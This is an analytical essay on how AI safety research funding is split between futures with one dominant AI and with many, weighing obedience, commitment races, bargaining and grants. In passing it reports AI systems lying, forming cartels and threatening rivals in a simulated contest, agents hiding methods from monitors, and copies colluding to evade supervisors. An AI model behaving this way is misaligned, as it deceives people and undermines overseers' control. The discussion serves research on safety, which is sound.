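Competition sometimes encourages investment in safety, however. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build products on one provider's AI, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Accidents are costly, so a safer firm can take business from its rivals. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, though the provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. The model covers minor errors, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Customers will notice those,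 but are much less likely to notice a small increase in the chance of a global catastrophe.

Gleave advises researchers to develop methods so good that every developer would want them. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. No law requires it, but a company that didn't use it would have a worse product. He also suggests making the relative safety of models more visible, since many people would accept a slightly less capable model that didn't lie about finishing a task.

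A method that companies adopt because it makes their models more useful will often lead them to deploy those models sooner, which is the effect that worried Critch. RLHF can also make a model more useful to everyone, including criminals. A method is more likely to pass the multipolar test if companies give up little by using it, but if they give up little because the method improves their product, it is less likely to pass the harm test.

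### When help turns into harm

Perfect obedience is the clearest example of an alignment success that could be dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that someone who wants to use an AI for a long, complicated plan needs it to follow instructions reliably. An AI that ignores its owner might seize power for itself, but it is a poor tool for an owner who wants to seize power. Corrigibility, which means that a system doesn't resist people correcting its goals, also makes it easier for whoever is in charge to give it worse ones.

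The number of powerful AIs matters here because it determines who else could stop an AI's owner. If there is only one, nobody outside can, so the AI's own refusal may be the last obstacle to a dictatorship, and a perfectly obedient AI would not refuse. Other powers could resist in a future with many, though more owners would have the chance to try something terrible.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a project on obedience lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 6% but raises the chance that the AI's owner becomes a permanent dictator from 5% to 8%. The project is worth doing if the two outcomes are equally bad, but not if the dictatorship is more than a third worse than the takeover. Two reasonable funders could therefore disagree about the project because they weigh the outcomes differently.

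Aligning an AI with everyone whose interests count morally might avoid this tradeoff, because there would be nobody left to use it against. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that this would protect people in practice, because anyone who can retrain the model could replace its broad goals with their own. Another possibility is an AI that keeps its original goals even when its owner's goals change. Such an AI is harder to misuse over a long period, but it may become misaligned as people's aims change.

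They see fewer problems with robustness research, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs. This research has no obvious direct misuse, although a perfectly stable model with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. Critch expected that robustness would never be very neglected, because companies need it to sell products. A project can therefore pass all three tests and still not need philanthropic funding.

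Skill at cooperation can also cause harm. AIs can use it to collude against people, and believable commitments make extortion easier, as Hammond and colleagues note. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that if a country can prove how it has bound its AI, adversaries may try to coerce it into binding the AI in ways that suit them. In a multipolar future, the same skill could also bring an enormous benefit by helping to avoid war. In a unipolar future there is no rival to make peace with, so better cooperation between copies of the one AI might mainly help them evade their supervisor.

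### The agendas compared

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements. They apply only if the research succeeds, and they don't account for how many people already work on each agenda.

| Agenda | Unipolar future | Multipolar future | Most likely way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | High: the owner can check the one system that matters most | High: each developer can check its own, but rivals need access to check each other's | People use the same tools to remove safeguards |
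| Honesty and lie detection | High: leaders can rely on what the system tells them | Medium to high: works within each power, but rivals may want AIs that bluff | Malicious users get more reliable answers |
| Scalable oversight | High: people must supervise a system that outclasses them | Medium: useful to everyone, but developers in a hurry may not pay for it | Developers release more capable systems sooner |
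| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Medium: useful only if the owner acts on the results | High: shows which of many models need safeguards | Developers who learn they are behind take more risks |
| Agent foundations | Medium: a leader might have time to apply the theory | Low to medium: depends on how much it costs to apply | Others use the theory to manipulate people |
| Value specification for one sovereign | High: mistakes may be permanent | Low: rivals won't accept it, though methods for combining preferences survive | One group's values become everyone's |
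| Obedience and correction | Mixed: prevents a takeover by the AI but helps its owner to dominate | Medium: other powers limit each owner, but there are more owners | People misuse systems that do whatever they are told |

Interpretability, AI systems' honesty with their own principals, and dangerous-capability evaluation rate highest. All three carry some risk, but their benefits seem to outweigh their possible harms in both futures. Scalable oversight would join them if it became cheap. The ratings for agent foundations are the least certain, because nobody knows what developers would have to do to follow a finished theory.

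### Could robust work be decisive nowhere?

The main objection to choosing research this way is that work that helps in both futures may not help enough in either. Suppose a robust project provides 7 units of protection in either future, while a specialised project provides 10 in a unipolar future and none in a multipolar one. If a unipolar future has a 60% chance, the robust project provides more protection on average, 7 units compared with 6. But if preventing a catastrophe takes 10 units, the specialised project has a 60% chance of preventing it and the robust project has no chance.

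Even a large budget for research that is useful in both futures can depend on a single research programme. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that interpretability will help in many areas or not at all, and describes it as very far from giving the confidence that safety would require. If interpretability fails, it will probably fail in both futures. A funder who put all $10 million into it would be hedged against uncertainty about the number of powerful systems, but fully exposed to the failure of that one programme.

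The reply is that partial solutions can add up. Two robust projects that each provide 7 units would pass the threshold of 10 in either future, whereas two specialised projects, one for each future, would only just reach it. Irving and Lau give an example of complementary methods in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, an essay based on a 2025 talk by Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Scalable oversight evaluates a model by its outputs, so the model may find shortcuts that look good from outside. Interpretability might catch some of those shortcuts, but its users still need a way to judge which behaviour is good.

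Robust work can also lead to major advances. Irving and Lau point out that public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, rests on a small number of ideas. People have approached alignment from relatively few angles, so a new idea might make a whole class of problems much easier. Evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would be useful too, because governments could consider it when deciding how much time to allow.

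How well partial alignment solutions combine depends on whether AI systems try to get around them. Irving and Lau describe two possible worlds. In one, alignment is a search for training methods that lead to good behaviour, and several imperfect methods can work together. In the other, it is a security problem in which capable systems exploit any gap, and a partial solution may be dangerous because it makes people feel safe. For example, two checks that each miss one hidden flaw in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but they may still miss nearly one in ten if the model is trying to fool both.

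Because nobody knows which world we are in, Irving and Lau prefer techniques that would help in both, including interpretability and tests that could show how adversarial the problem is. Their argument seems good enough to justify spending a large share of a budget on such work, as long as the money is spread over methods that would fail for different reasons. The argument is much weaker for problems that exist only between rivals. For example, two states can inspect each other's AI systems, find nothing wrong, and still have no way to settle which side should give up a disputed strait.

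## Is research that matters only in a multipolar world worth funding?

Research that could help two rival states settle a dispute over a strait is worth almost nothing if one of them can already dictate terms to the other. The case for funding it depends on several assumptions, and the chance that all of them are true can be small even if each is fairly likely.

### A chain of conditions

In 2024 a safety researcher made the case for this work in a proposal for large experiments on populations of AI agents. Developers give agents certain properties and put them in certain positions, and the agents then interact with one another and with everyone else. Alignment research has mostly tried to influence the agents' properties. The researcher argued that it is worth trying to influence their interactions too, and that sceptics should have to explain why interactions don't matter.

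This research makes a difference only if several conditions hold. The future has to be multipolar, and each AI has to be aligned with its owner well enough for people to shape how it deals with other AIs. Capable, aligned AIs also have to fail to prevent catastrophic conflict by themselves, which the researcher thinks is 65% likely. As with any research, the work also has to find something useful, and the right people have to use it.

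| Condition | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future is multipolar | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| The AIs are aligned well enough with their owners | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| They don't prevent catastrophic conflict unaided | 30% | 65% | 80% |
| Research finds something that would prevent it | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| The right people use it in time | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All five | 0.05% | 2% | 16% |

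Only the 65% comes from the proposal. The other figures are invented to show how the multiplication works, and each applies only if the conditions above it hold.

A 2% chance that multipolar research helps looks low, but research on single systems also depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment fails without more research, a 30% chance that more research finds a remedy, and a 70% chance that developers use it. The combined chance is 10.5%, about 5.4 times the figure for multipolar research.

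If success is equally valuable in both cases and returns are logarithmic, the next researcher adds the same value in either field when single-agent work has 5.4 times as many people as multipolar work. With 550 people working on single systems, the break-even point is about 100 multipolar specialists. If there are only 50, the next specialist is worth about twice as much as the next single-agent researcher, despite the longer chain.

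The break-even point is about 3 people in the pessimistic column and about 820 in the optimistic one. The earlier guess was that 5 to 12 people specialised in these problems in 2025. Game theorists and arms-control experts outside the field might add the equivalent of 100 more. On the middle figures, the field is about the right size if those outsiders are counted and far too small if they aren't.

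Chains like this can mislead, because anyone can make a project look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps. This one is still useful for comparing objections, since most of them amount to a claim that one of the percentages is much too high.

### If one AI pulls away quickly

Most people who dismiss multipolar research expect one AI to leave the rest far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends part of this view in *AGI Ruin*. He points out that the program AlphaZero went far beyond everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself, and he expects that human ability and learning speed won't limit general AI either. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few days, it might have no rivals strong enough that it needed to make deals with them.

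Some supporters of research for a world with many AIs accept that it may be of little use in other futures. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay supporting coalitions between people and AIs, concedes that its plan may not help much if a fast takeoff happens soon.

The Go example shows how quickly a program can pass human level, but it doesn't show that others can't build a similar one. The objection also works only for someone who is nearly certain that the future won't be multipolar. Even if a multipolar future had only a 5% chance, well below the range that seemed defensible earlier, the break-even point would be about 13 specialists. That is still slightly more than the number guessed for 2025, although outside help would easily make up the difference.

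Rivalry could also matter in a future that ends up unipolar. If several developers compete for years before one wins, their dealings with each other may determine who wins and what values the winner's AI has. If multipolar research has a one-in-five chance of being useful in a unipolar future, the first figure in the middle column rises from 40% to 52%, and the break-even point rises to about 130 people.

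### Won't capable AIs find the bargains themselves?

According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), Yudkowsky also expects very capable AIs to make peace through agreements that leave each of them with at least as much of what it values as it could have won by fighting. Ideally, the AIs would read each other's code, negotiate, and adopt a single shared goal that reflected the deal.

For example, suppose two AIs, A and B, are competing for 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 30 units, and A would win 60% of the time. If they fight, A can expect 42 units and B 28. Both do much better if they split the resources 60/40 instead, so it is puzzling that rational agents would ever fight.

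*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) builds on the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of war, one of which is private information. Suppose B has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90%, while A still thinks B's chance is 40%. B now expects 63 units from a war and A expects 42. Together they expect 105, so no division of the 100 units satisfies both. B could reveal the weapon, but A might then find a defence against it. Rival AIs may disagree about who would win even more than rival armies do, because an AI's capabilities are hard to measure.

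Agents may also fight because they can't commit to peace. If B is growing stronger, A may attack now because B can't commit to not exploiting its strength later. Two countries could draw lots for a holy site that can't be divided, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Even agents that can keep their commitments may make incompatible ones, like the two demands for 60% of the same resource described earlier.

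AIs may be much better than people at sharing information and making binding promises. A and B could each make a copy of itself, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the two sides need for a deal. B's weapon would then stay secret. Clifton gives three reasons why AIs might fight anyway:

- It takes time to build a successor that rivals can inspect, and an AI that stops to do this might fall dangerously behind.
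- AIs might be able to start a destructive war before they are able to inspect one another or redesign themselves.
- The only way to find out how willing a very complex AI is to fight might be to run expensive simulations of it.

The danger therefore seems greatest early in a takeoff, when AIs can already do enormous damage but aren't yet good at making peace. Even later, AIs that can share information and keep promises could still make incompatible commitments.

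An aligned AI should at least consult its owner before it starts a war, but that might not be enough. If the AI's design makes it unable to reveal information or make binding commitments, the owner couldn't fix this in the middle of a crisis. The AI might have unintentionally distorted its owner's judgement, or an earlier catastrophe might have left nobody to ask. An owner who has never thought about commitments might also approve a bad one.

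*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (Google DeepMind, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. Developers mostly train AI as if the rest of the world were a fixed source of feedback. Once the AI is in use, people and other systems change their behaviour in response, so its training no longer matches its situation. On this view, an AI could be superb at solving tasks and still be bad at reaching agreements with others. This is plausible, but it concerns current training methods, and developers are already starting to train agents in groups.

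### Racing to commit first

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how intelligent agents could end up with incompatible commitments. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver has to swerve. Agents that care only about consequences therefore have a reason to commit first. If both drivers throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

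In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One considers a demand unreasonable if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Many years later they meet and are locked into a war.

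Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units, and A could use all of them but B could use only 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50 units, because that split maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side two-thirds of the most it could use, which is about 67 units for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to demanding 67 and B to demanding 50, each thinks its own demand is fair and that the other is trying to bully it.

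Both AIs would be wiser to learn more before committing to anything, but Kokotajlo argues that each has a reason to act before it has finished thinking, since the other may be learning about it and adjusting. Serious threats are fairly rare among people, but most people can't bind themselves to a threat for life, whereas an AI might do so by changing its code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem, but is less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists.

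A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that superintelligence would avoid the problem. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now defends only the weaker claim that the proposed method might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. One person's mistake is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, but it shows that a seemingly obvious solution may not work.

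Even people who do this research accept part of the objection. DiGiovanni thinks that even without help, capable AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements, which make failed bargaining less harmful. He still argues for working on them now, because early AIs or their owners might carelessly rule them out, and even a small reduction in that risk could be very valuable. He has found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even with plenty of background material.

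The 65% therefore looks somewhat high. AIs that are much better than people at most things will probably be better at bargaining too, and the fight over programming languages ended in a truce far more often with Anthropic's most capable model. But it would be surprising if the chance of failure were close to zero, given how much damage AIs could do before they became good at this. At 20% instead of 65%, the break-even point falls from about 100 specialists to about 31. (If aligned AIs could do the research themselves in time, there would also be less reason for people to start now.)

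### Does alignment come first in both futures?

According to the 2021 reply, alignment should be a top priority in both futures, and a slow takeoff wouldn't make it less urgent. A ten-year takeoff might be too short to solve alignment, especially if developers then needed years to agree that the solution was worth using. Researchers were also following many routes to general AI. Someone had to find out which were safest long before any got close to it, because nobody can stop people from using software that is already public.

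This is a good reason to have many people working on alignment, but it doesn't determine who should be hired next. A hospital needs surgeons more than anaesthetists, but one with fifty surgeons and no anaesthetist should hire an anaesthetist. The person who gave the reply also said there was work to do specifically for a multipolar future.

Another version of the objection is harder to answer. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, MIRI's Soares argues that alignment researchers themselves neglect the most important problem. He expects that once an AI becomes generally intelligent, its abilities will improve sharply and many of the properties that kept it aligned will fail. If he is right, a funder should compare multipolar research with work on that problem, not with the average alignment project.

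Neglect is an argument for multipolar research only if no more important problem is equally neglected. Suppose Soares's problem accounts for half of the 10.5% chance in the single-agent chain, but only 50 of the 550 people work on it. With 50 specialists on the multipolar side too, another multipolar specialist is worth only about 0.37 times as much as another person on Soares's problem.

Soares's worry also affects the multipolar chain directly. If the chance that AIs will be aligned well enough is 10% instead of 50%, the break-even point falls to about 20 people, assuming the figure for single-agent research stays the same.

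By 2025, MIRI's governance researchers had concluded that the most credible way to avoid extinction was to halt the development of the most advanced AI. They wanted governments to build an "off switch" in advance, the ability to monitor AI development and restrict it if necessary. An international halt would require the United States and China each to check that the other wasn't cheating. People who are very pessimistic about alignment may therefore still want some research on checkable promises, even if they have no use for research on how AIs could bargain with each other.

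### Are societies of AIs too chaotic to study?

Groups of AIs can be chaotic, and nobody can simulate more than a tiny fraction of the ways AIs might enter the world. The 2024 proposal acknowledges that its experiments may therefore be uninformative. Letting the agents use the internet or operate real equipment would make the experiments more realistic, but also dangerous if the agents are very capable. The proposal predicts mostly modest findings, such as that one kind of market is more likely than another to end in disaster, and few discoveries of entirely new dangers.

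It answers that people already use rough simulations to study complicated systems. Militaries have played war games for more than a century, and epidemiologists simulate how a virus spreads from person to person. These methods can show which policies tend to go badly, even though they can't predict exactly what will happen. Similar experiments on AI could test whether believable commitments help or harm agents that make mistakes, or whether changing a minority of the agents improves outcomes for everyone.

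Some evidence from 2026 suggests that groups of AIs may be more predictable than groups of people. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model on the same programming project at once, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better by cooperating, the agents all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment. This uniformity is bad for safety, because when one agent makes a mistake the others make it too, but it makes the group easier to study. However, a multipolar world would contain models from different developers, which would probably behave less uniformly.

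Researchers can sometimes also find the cause of a group's behaviour. According to Anderson, Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. After this training, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened its rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between AI-run businesses. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

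This fits one of Clifton's concerns. If developers select whichever AI does best relative to its opponents, they reward it for harming them as well as for improving its own score. Over time this could produce an AI that values harm to others for its own sake, making it more willing to fight. Developers could avoid that kind of selection without predicting exactly what goals the AI would learn, and doing so might help even if the AI turned out to be misaligned. They would probably have to do this early, before the AI learned to behave well merely to pass its training.

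Research on bargaining between superintelligences has no such experiments to rely on. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a talk, compares worlds with one AI to worlds with many, and says of those with many that "we kind of have no real clue what's going on". This could mean that easy discoveries remain, or that the subject is hard. Critch gave some support to the second view when he recalled concluding, around 2016, that people would neglect multipolar risks because these risks are harder to turn into definite research problems. If research has a 10% chance of finding something useful instead of 30%, the break-even point is about 34 specialists.

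Chaos therefore seems a weak objection to experiments on how training affects an agent's willingness to fight, but a much stronger one to attempts to predict how a whole economy of AIs would develop.

### Could the research do harm?

Research on how agents work together may make them more capable, including at harmful tasks. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security holes in 15 open-source projects. The best group found 266, using 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Agents of the same model working separately found 21, using 6.5 million tokens. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because about half of its discoveries were in parts of the code that the separate agents weren't supposed to search. In the parts that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per security hole. But the two methods had only 12 holes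 in common, so an attacker who already used separate agents could find many more by adding a group that works together.

Companies will pay for this kind of teamwork anyway, so a small grant probably adds little to the danger. The concern is more serious for research that makes commitments believable, which companies may have less reason to fund. Clifton warns that perfect commitments might prevent some wars, but that commitments only slightly better than today's might cause more.

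Suppose threats are so hard to believe that nobody makes any. If threats become fairly believable, aggressive AIs might make 100 of them. Their targets refuse 30, and the aggressors carry out 20 of those. If threats become completely believable, the targets give in to all 100, so there is a lot of extortion but no fighting. Research that moves the world from hardly believable threats to fairly believable ones would cause 20 fights.

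Peace between AIs might also be bad for people. Despite their long history of fighting one another, European powers divided up most of Africa largely without going to war with each other. Their skill at making treaties didn't help the people who lived there. If AIs aren't aligned with anyone, being good at bargaining may just help them take control together. So this research is much safer if single-agent alignment succeeds, which makes it hard to recommend as insurance against alignment failing.

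Training methods can do harm too. Besides the tradeoff between collusion and conflict, Anderson warns that rewarding each member of a team for its own contribution may lead agents to exaggerate what they did and hide their methods so that others can't take the credit. He doubts that having another AI watch for bad behaviour would solve this, because the agents would still gain from behaving badly and might learn to hide it.

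Some projects are less likely to backfire. Safe Pareto improvements, for example, aren't meant to increase either side's demands. DiGiovanni plans to test for clear mistakes, such as a model recommending an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives. He avoids trying to change how models bargain in general, because that could have large side effects.

Even a small risk of harm matters when the chance of success is only 2%. If a project had a 1% chance of causing an equally large catastrophe, that would cancel half its expected benefit. Funders should probably be much more willing to support research on preventing and limiting conflict than research that makes AIs better at making binding commitments in general.

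### Do we need better institutions instead?

Another objection is that conflicts between aligned AIs are dangerous, but technical research is not the remedy. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AIs which serve their owners faithfully will inherit their owners' conflicts, and will act much too fast for existing human procedures to settle them. It argues that no AI can judge these conflicts, because the people affected wouldn't all accept its authority, and concludes that only democratic procedures can produce decisions that everybody will respect.

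This is a good argument for law, but it also shows why law might need technical help. If AIs act too fast for human procedures, someone has to find a way to slow them down or apply people's decisions at the AIs' speed. Within one country, a court could fine the owner of an agent that ignored the rules. But no such court can control two hostile states, and any treaty between them would depend on each being able to check what the other's AI was doing.

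Anthropic's experiments also suggest that technical work and institutions should be developed together. Some of its agents trusted a source that was lying to them, while others ignored a colleague who had the one decisive fact. Making agents more suspicious would help with the liar but make it even harder for the colleague to persuade them. People deal with this partly through reputation, courts and peer review, which reward honesty and discourage deception. Agents have few equivalents so far, and designing such institutions requires knowing how agents respond to incentives.

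Critch's career is the most interesting evidence for the objection. He worked at MIRI on controlling a single AI, then turned to multipolar risks. He began with game theory for agents that can read each other's code, then moved to video game environments in which characters look after one another. He now runs a healthcare company that uses AI to collect patients' records, research their medical questions and help them prepare for appointments.

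He explains the change in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* (2024). He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2050 at about 85%. Of this, 35 percentage points came from people losing control of one of the first general AIs, and 50 from a slower process in which people survived the arrival of general AI but gradually handed it the economy. Obedient AI wouldn't prevent the slower process, because some of the people giving the orders wouldn't mind if machines replaced humanity. After talking with hundreds of colleagues, he thought that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt this way.

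His remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. Companies in these industries have a commercial reason to keep people alive and well, and if they gain enough from AI, they could lobby for laws that protect human life and health. He wants humanity to have the kind of influence over regulation that a powerful industry has today.

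Several readers were unconvinced. One asked how people could keep this influence if they no longer had economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they couldn't, and said people would have to keep some of that power to survive. Another reader pointed out that most powerful people would strongly oppose human extinction, so the main difficulty might be getting them to agree that it was coming. AI that helped people understand their situation might then do more good than new healthcare companies.

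Critch's move is weak evidence that game theory is useless. His main worry is that a machine economy will gradually replace humans, and better bargains between machines do little to stop that. Commitments and verification matter more for preventing war between rival powers. His example is more relevant to funders who share his worry, and they should probably look at industry and government as well as laboratories. His example also suggests that a useful grant might pay a lawyer and a computer scientist to work on the same treaty problem.

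### Which disagreements are about values?

Most of these disputes are factual, even if nobody can settle them yet. The same evidence could change minds on both sides about whether one AI will become far more powerful than the others, whether capable AIs will make incompatible commitments, or whether experiments will resemble the real world. Whether alignment should come first is largely factual too, because it depends on how much one more researcher would achieve in each area.

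How bad a war between AIs would be depends partly on one's values. To win concessions, an AI might threaten whatever its rival's owner cared about most. For instance, it might say it will create huge numbers of minds and make them suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, focuses on worst-case risks from advanced AI. Some supporters of this kind of work consider suffering on that scale much worse than extinction.

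Suppose one in ten of the catastrophic conflicts that the research might prevent would involve suffering on that scale, and a funder thinks such a conflict would be 50 times as bad as extinction. If the other conflicts are as bad as extinction, the average conflict is 5.9 times as bad. The break-even point then rises from about 100 specialists to about 600, assuming that the failures single-agent research prevents are no worse than extinction. A funder who gives suffering no extra weight would stay at 100, even if both funders agreed on every probability in the chain.

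The funder who worries most about suffering also has more reason to care about conflict between misaligned AIs. If AIs have already taken control from people, a war between them matters little to someone who cares only about human survival, but it could still cause enormous suffering. The value of the research to the worried funder therefore depends less on AIs being aligned well enough. But a misaligned AI's behavior is hard to influence, so the research would be less likely to succeed.

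Funding choices can also depend on views about who may settle a conflict. Suppose AIs could reliably prevent wars through deals that most people didn't understand and had never voted on. Someone who cared only about preventing war would welcome this, while someone who thought people had a right to decide such things for themselves might prefer a slower and riskier arrangement. The two might fund different research even if both were sure that the future would be multipolar.

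## How do funders divide their money?

No major funder of AI safety seems to have published its odds of a unipolar future, or a target for dividing its money between unipolar and multipolar futures. The actual split results from many separate decisions. Some funders specialise in problems between agents, while others spread their money across all of AI safety or across philanthropy in general.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

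The Cooperative AI Foundation, the main specialist funder, began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss non-profit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, according to the foundation's announcement at the time. The donor renamed itself Polaris Ventures in 2022, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023), an entry in a wiki for effective altruists. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

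The Cooperative AI Foundation spent about £4.2 million from 2022 to 2024, including about £2.55 million in grants to institutions, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. It also runs summer schools, retreats and contests, and does some research of its own.

By July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 17 grants worth about $3.7 million. The first twelve appear in Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) and the other five in Cooperative AI Foundation (2025). Four more grants from 2025 weren't on the list yet. The totals below are approximate because the grants are in four currencies, and some grants could fit in more than one row.

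| Subject | Grants | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and simulating cooperation | 5 | $1.7 million | How well language models negotiate |
| Theory and training methods | 7 | $1.3 million | Game theory for advanced AI agents |
| Helping groups of people decide or negotiate | 2 | $0.45 million | AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises |
| Conflict, coercion and spite | 3 | $0.2 million | Risks to international peace from interacting AI agents |

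The last row comes closest to covering conflict between rival powers, and it accounts for only about 5% of the money. The grant on international peace, 373,000 Swedish kronor (about $40,000), paid for a scoping study. Most of the other projects would be useful in any world where agents have different owners, including one with a single dominant power.

That 5% excludes the lab that Vincent Conitzer leads at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it gave the lab $500,000 and its own donor gave another $3 million directly. If all the lab's work counts as research on conflict between rivals, the share rises to about a fifth of the foundation's grants. Including the donor's direct gift raises it to more than half, so one large gift can affect the split more than all of a specialist funder's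 smaller grants.

The Cooperative AI Foundation prefers to fund work that wouldn't happen otherwise, which mostly rules out research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, according to its *Research Grants 2025*. It also generally turns down projects on aligning one AI with one person. It gives lower priority to research on agents that all share a goal, since it thinks the most important failures happen between agents with different goals. These rules steer it away from research on teamwork among copies of one company's AI, which the company has good reason to fund.

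The Cooperative AI Foundation also prefers research that improves cooperation more than it improves harmful abilities such as deception. This rule is sensible, but hard to apply to a two-page proposal. One of the foundation's 2025 grants funds ways to measure AI systems' coercive abilities, which might make such judgements easier.

Money doesn't seem to have been the main limit on the foundation's grants in 2024. It had planned to commit up to £1.57 million if it received enough good proposals, but awarded £657,000 (Tilli, 2025, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*). It ended the year with £2.7 million in reserve (Open Charities, *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*), enough for about 19 months at that year's rate of spending. Good proposals may have been scarce, but the foundation also reorganised its grant programme that year, which could have delayed some awards.

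The Cooperative AI Foundation's strategy (2024) was to support a wide range of activities at first, learn what worked, and then make bolder bets. This keeps options open, but only within cooperative AI.

### The joint call of June 2026

The joint call by Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation has a budget of up to $10 million, almost three times the total value of the 17 grants listed above. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supports the call.

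Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or for $300,000 to $1 million for something more ambitious, with one or two years to do it. If every project received the maximum for its tier, the budget would cover 33 small projects or ten large ones. The funders wanted proposals in four areas:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the study of how groups of agents gain abilities, become unstable or fail
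- stress tests of the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment
- ways to monitor and control large populations of agents.

Only the work on commitments is likely to depend on a multipolar world, so counting the whole $10 million would probably overstate how well multipolar futures are covered.

The criteria are close to the Cooperative AI Foundation's own. According to the foundation, applicants had to show that companies are unlikely to solve the problem because of a failure of markets, coordination or incentives. Companies can take part in a project but can't lead it. Schmidt Sciences usually pays for one year at a time and doesn't guarantee the next, but it can pay for several years in advance if a university isn't allowed to hire otherwise.

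The funders expected to tell applicants their decisions in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation had posted no awards on its blog by 26 October, and there seems to have been no public announcement since, though the funders may have told successful applicants privately. Until they publish a list, outsiders can't tell how much of the money will go to research on rivalry between powers and how much to research on safer online shopping.

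### Funding a preferred future

The Foresight Institute states more clearly than any other funder discussed here whether it prefers a future with one powerful AI or many. Its 2026 request for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, asks for ways to help AI systems coordinate without giving all the power to one model, lab or government. The institute wants a multipolar world to "become more capable while staying safe".

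Most of the grants are between $30,000 and $100,000. One area covers agents that monitor and check one another without a central authority. Foresight is particularly interested in Critch's idea that agents could agree to respect one another's boundaries instead of trying to combine everyone's preferences into one goal. Each party would then keep something safe to fall back on if cooperation broke down. The other areas cover where people should keep control and whether insurers could price the risks of AI.

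The Foresight Institute's earlier programme on multi-agent safety supported simulations of multipolar scenarios, tests of whether AI agents collude through hidden messages, and software for workshops in which officials act out the development of AI. The institute lists the Cooperative AI Foundation among the recipients, so one specialist funder has also funded another.

A funder can prefer a multipolar future without expecting one. Even a funder who thought such a future only 20% likely might spend everything on it, because its grants could make that future more likely as well as safer. Suppose a multipolar future has a 60% chance of going well and a unipolar one has a 40% chance. Making the multipolar future one percentage point more likely then raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.2 points. Making it one point safer also adds 0.2 points, because it has only a 20% chance of happening.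 Foresight's grants are therefore weak evidence of how likely it thinks a multipolar future is, and copying them would be a poor hedge for someone who thinks a unipolar future is safer.

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme has a similar aim but far more money, nearly £50 million. The first cohort in ARIA's *Funded projects* includes seven teams building tools and two working on theory. One team is designing protocols for agents to interact, and another is hiding identifying marks in robots' movements. One of the theory teams is studying models that produce a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA will add projects every quarter.

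Counting all of this money as multi-agent safety funding would overstate how much the field receives. One team, for instance, supplies others with data from automated manufacturing, work that is at most indirectly connected to preventing a catastrophe.

### How generalists treat multi-agent work

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications in its first round. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total available at £27 million, up from about £15 million at the launch in July 2025. One of the three projects it chose to feature uses the economics of rules and incentives to design institutions around AI systems, and could help with many systems or with one. The institute's description of alignment, making AI follow human intentions and stay under human control, sounds narrower, like research on single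 systems.

The announcement has no breakdown of the £27 million by number of agents. If even 5% went to multi-agent work, that would be £1.35 million, about twice what the Cooperative AI Foundation awarded in 2024.

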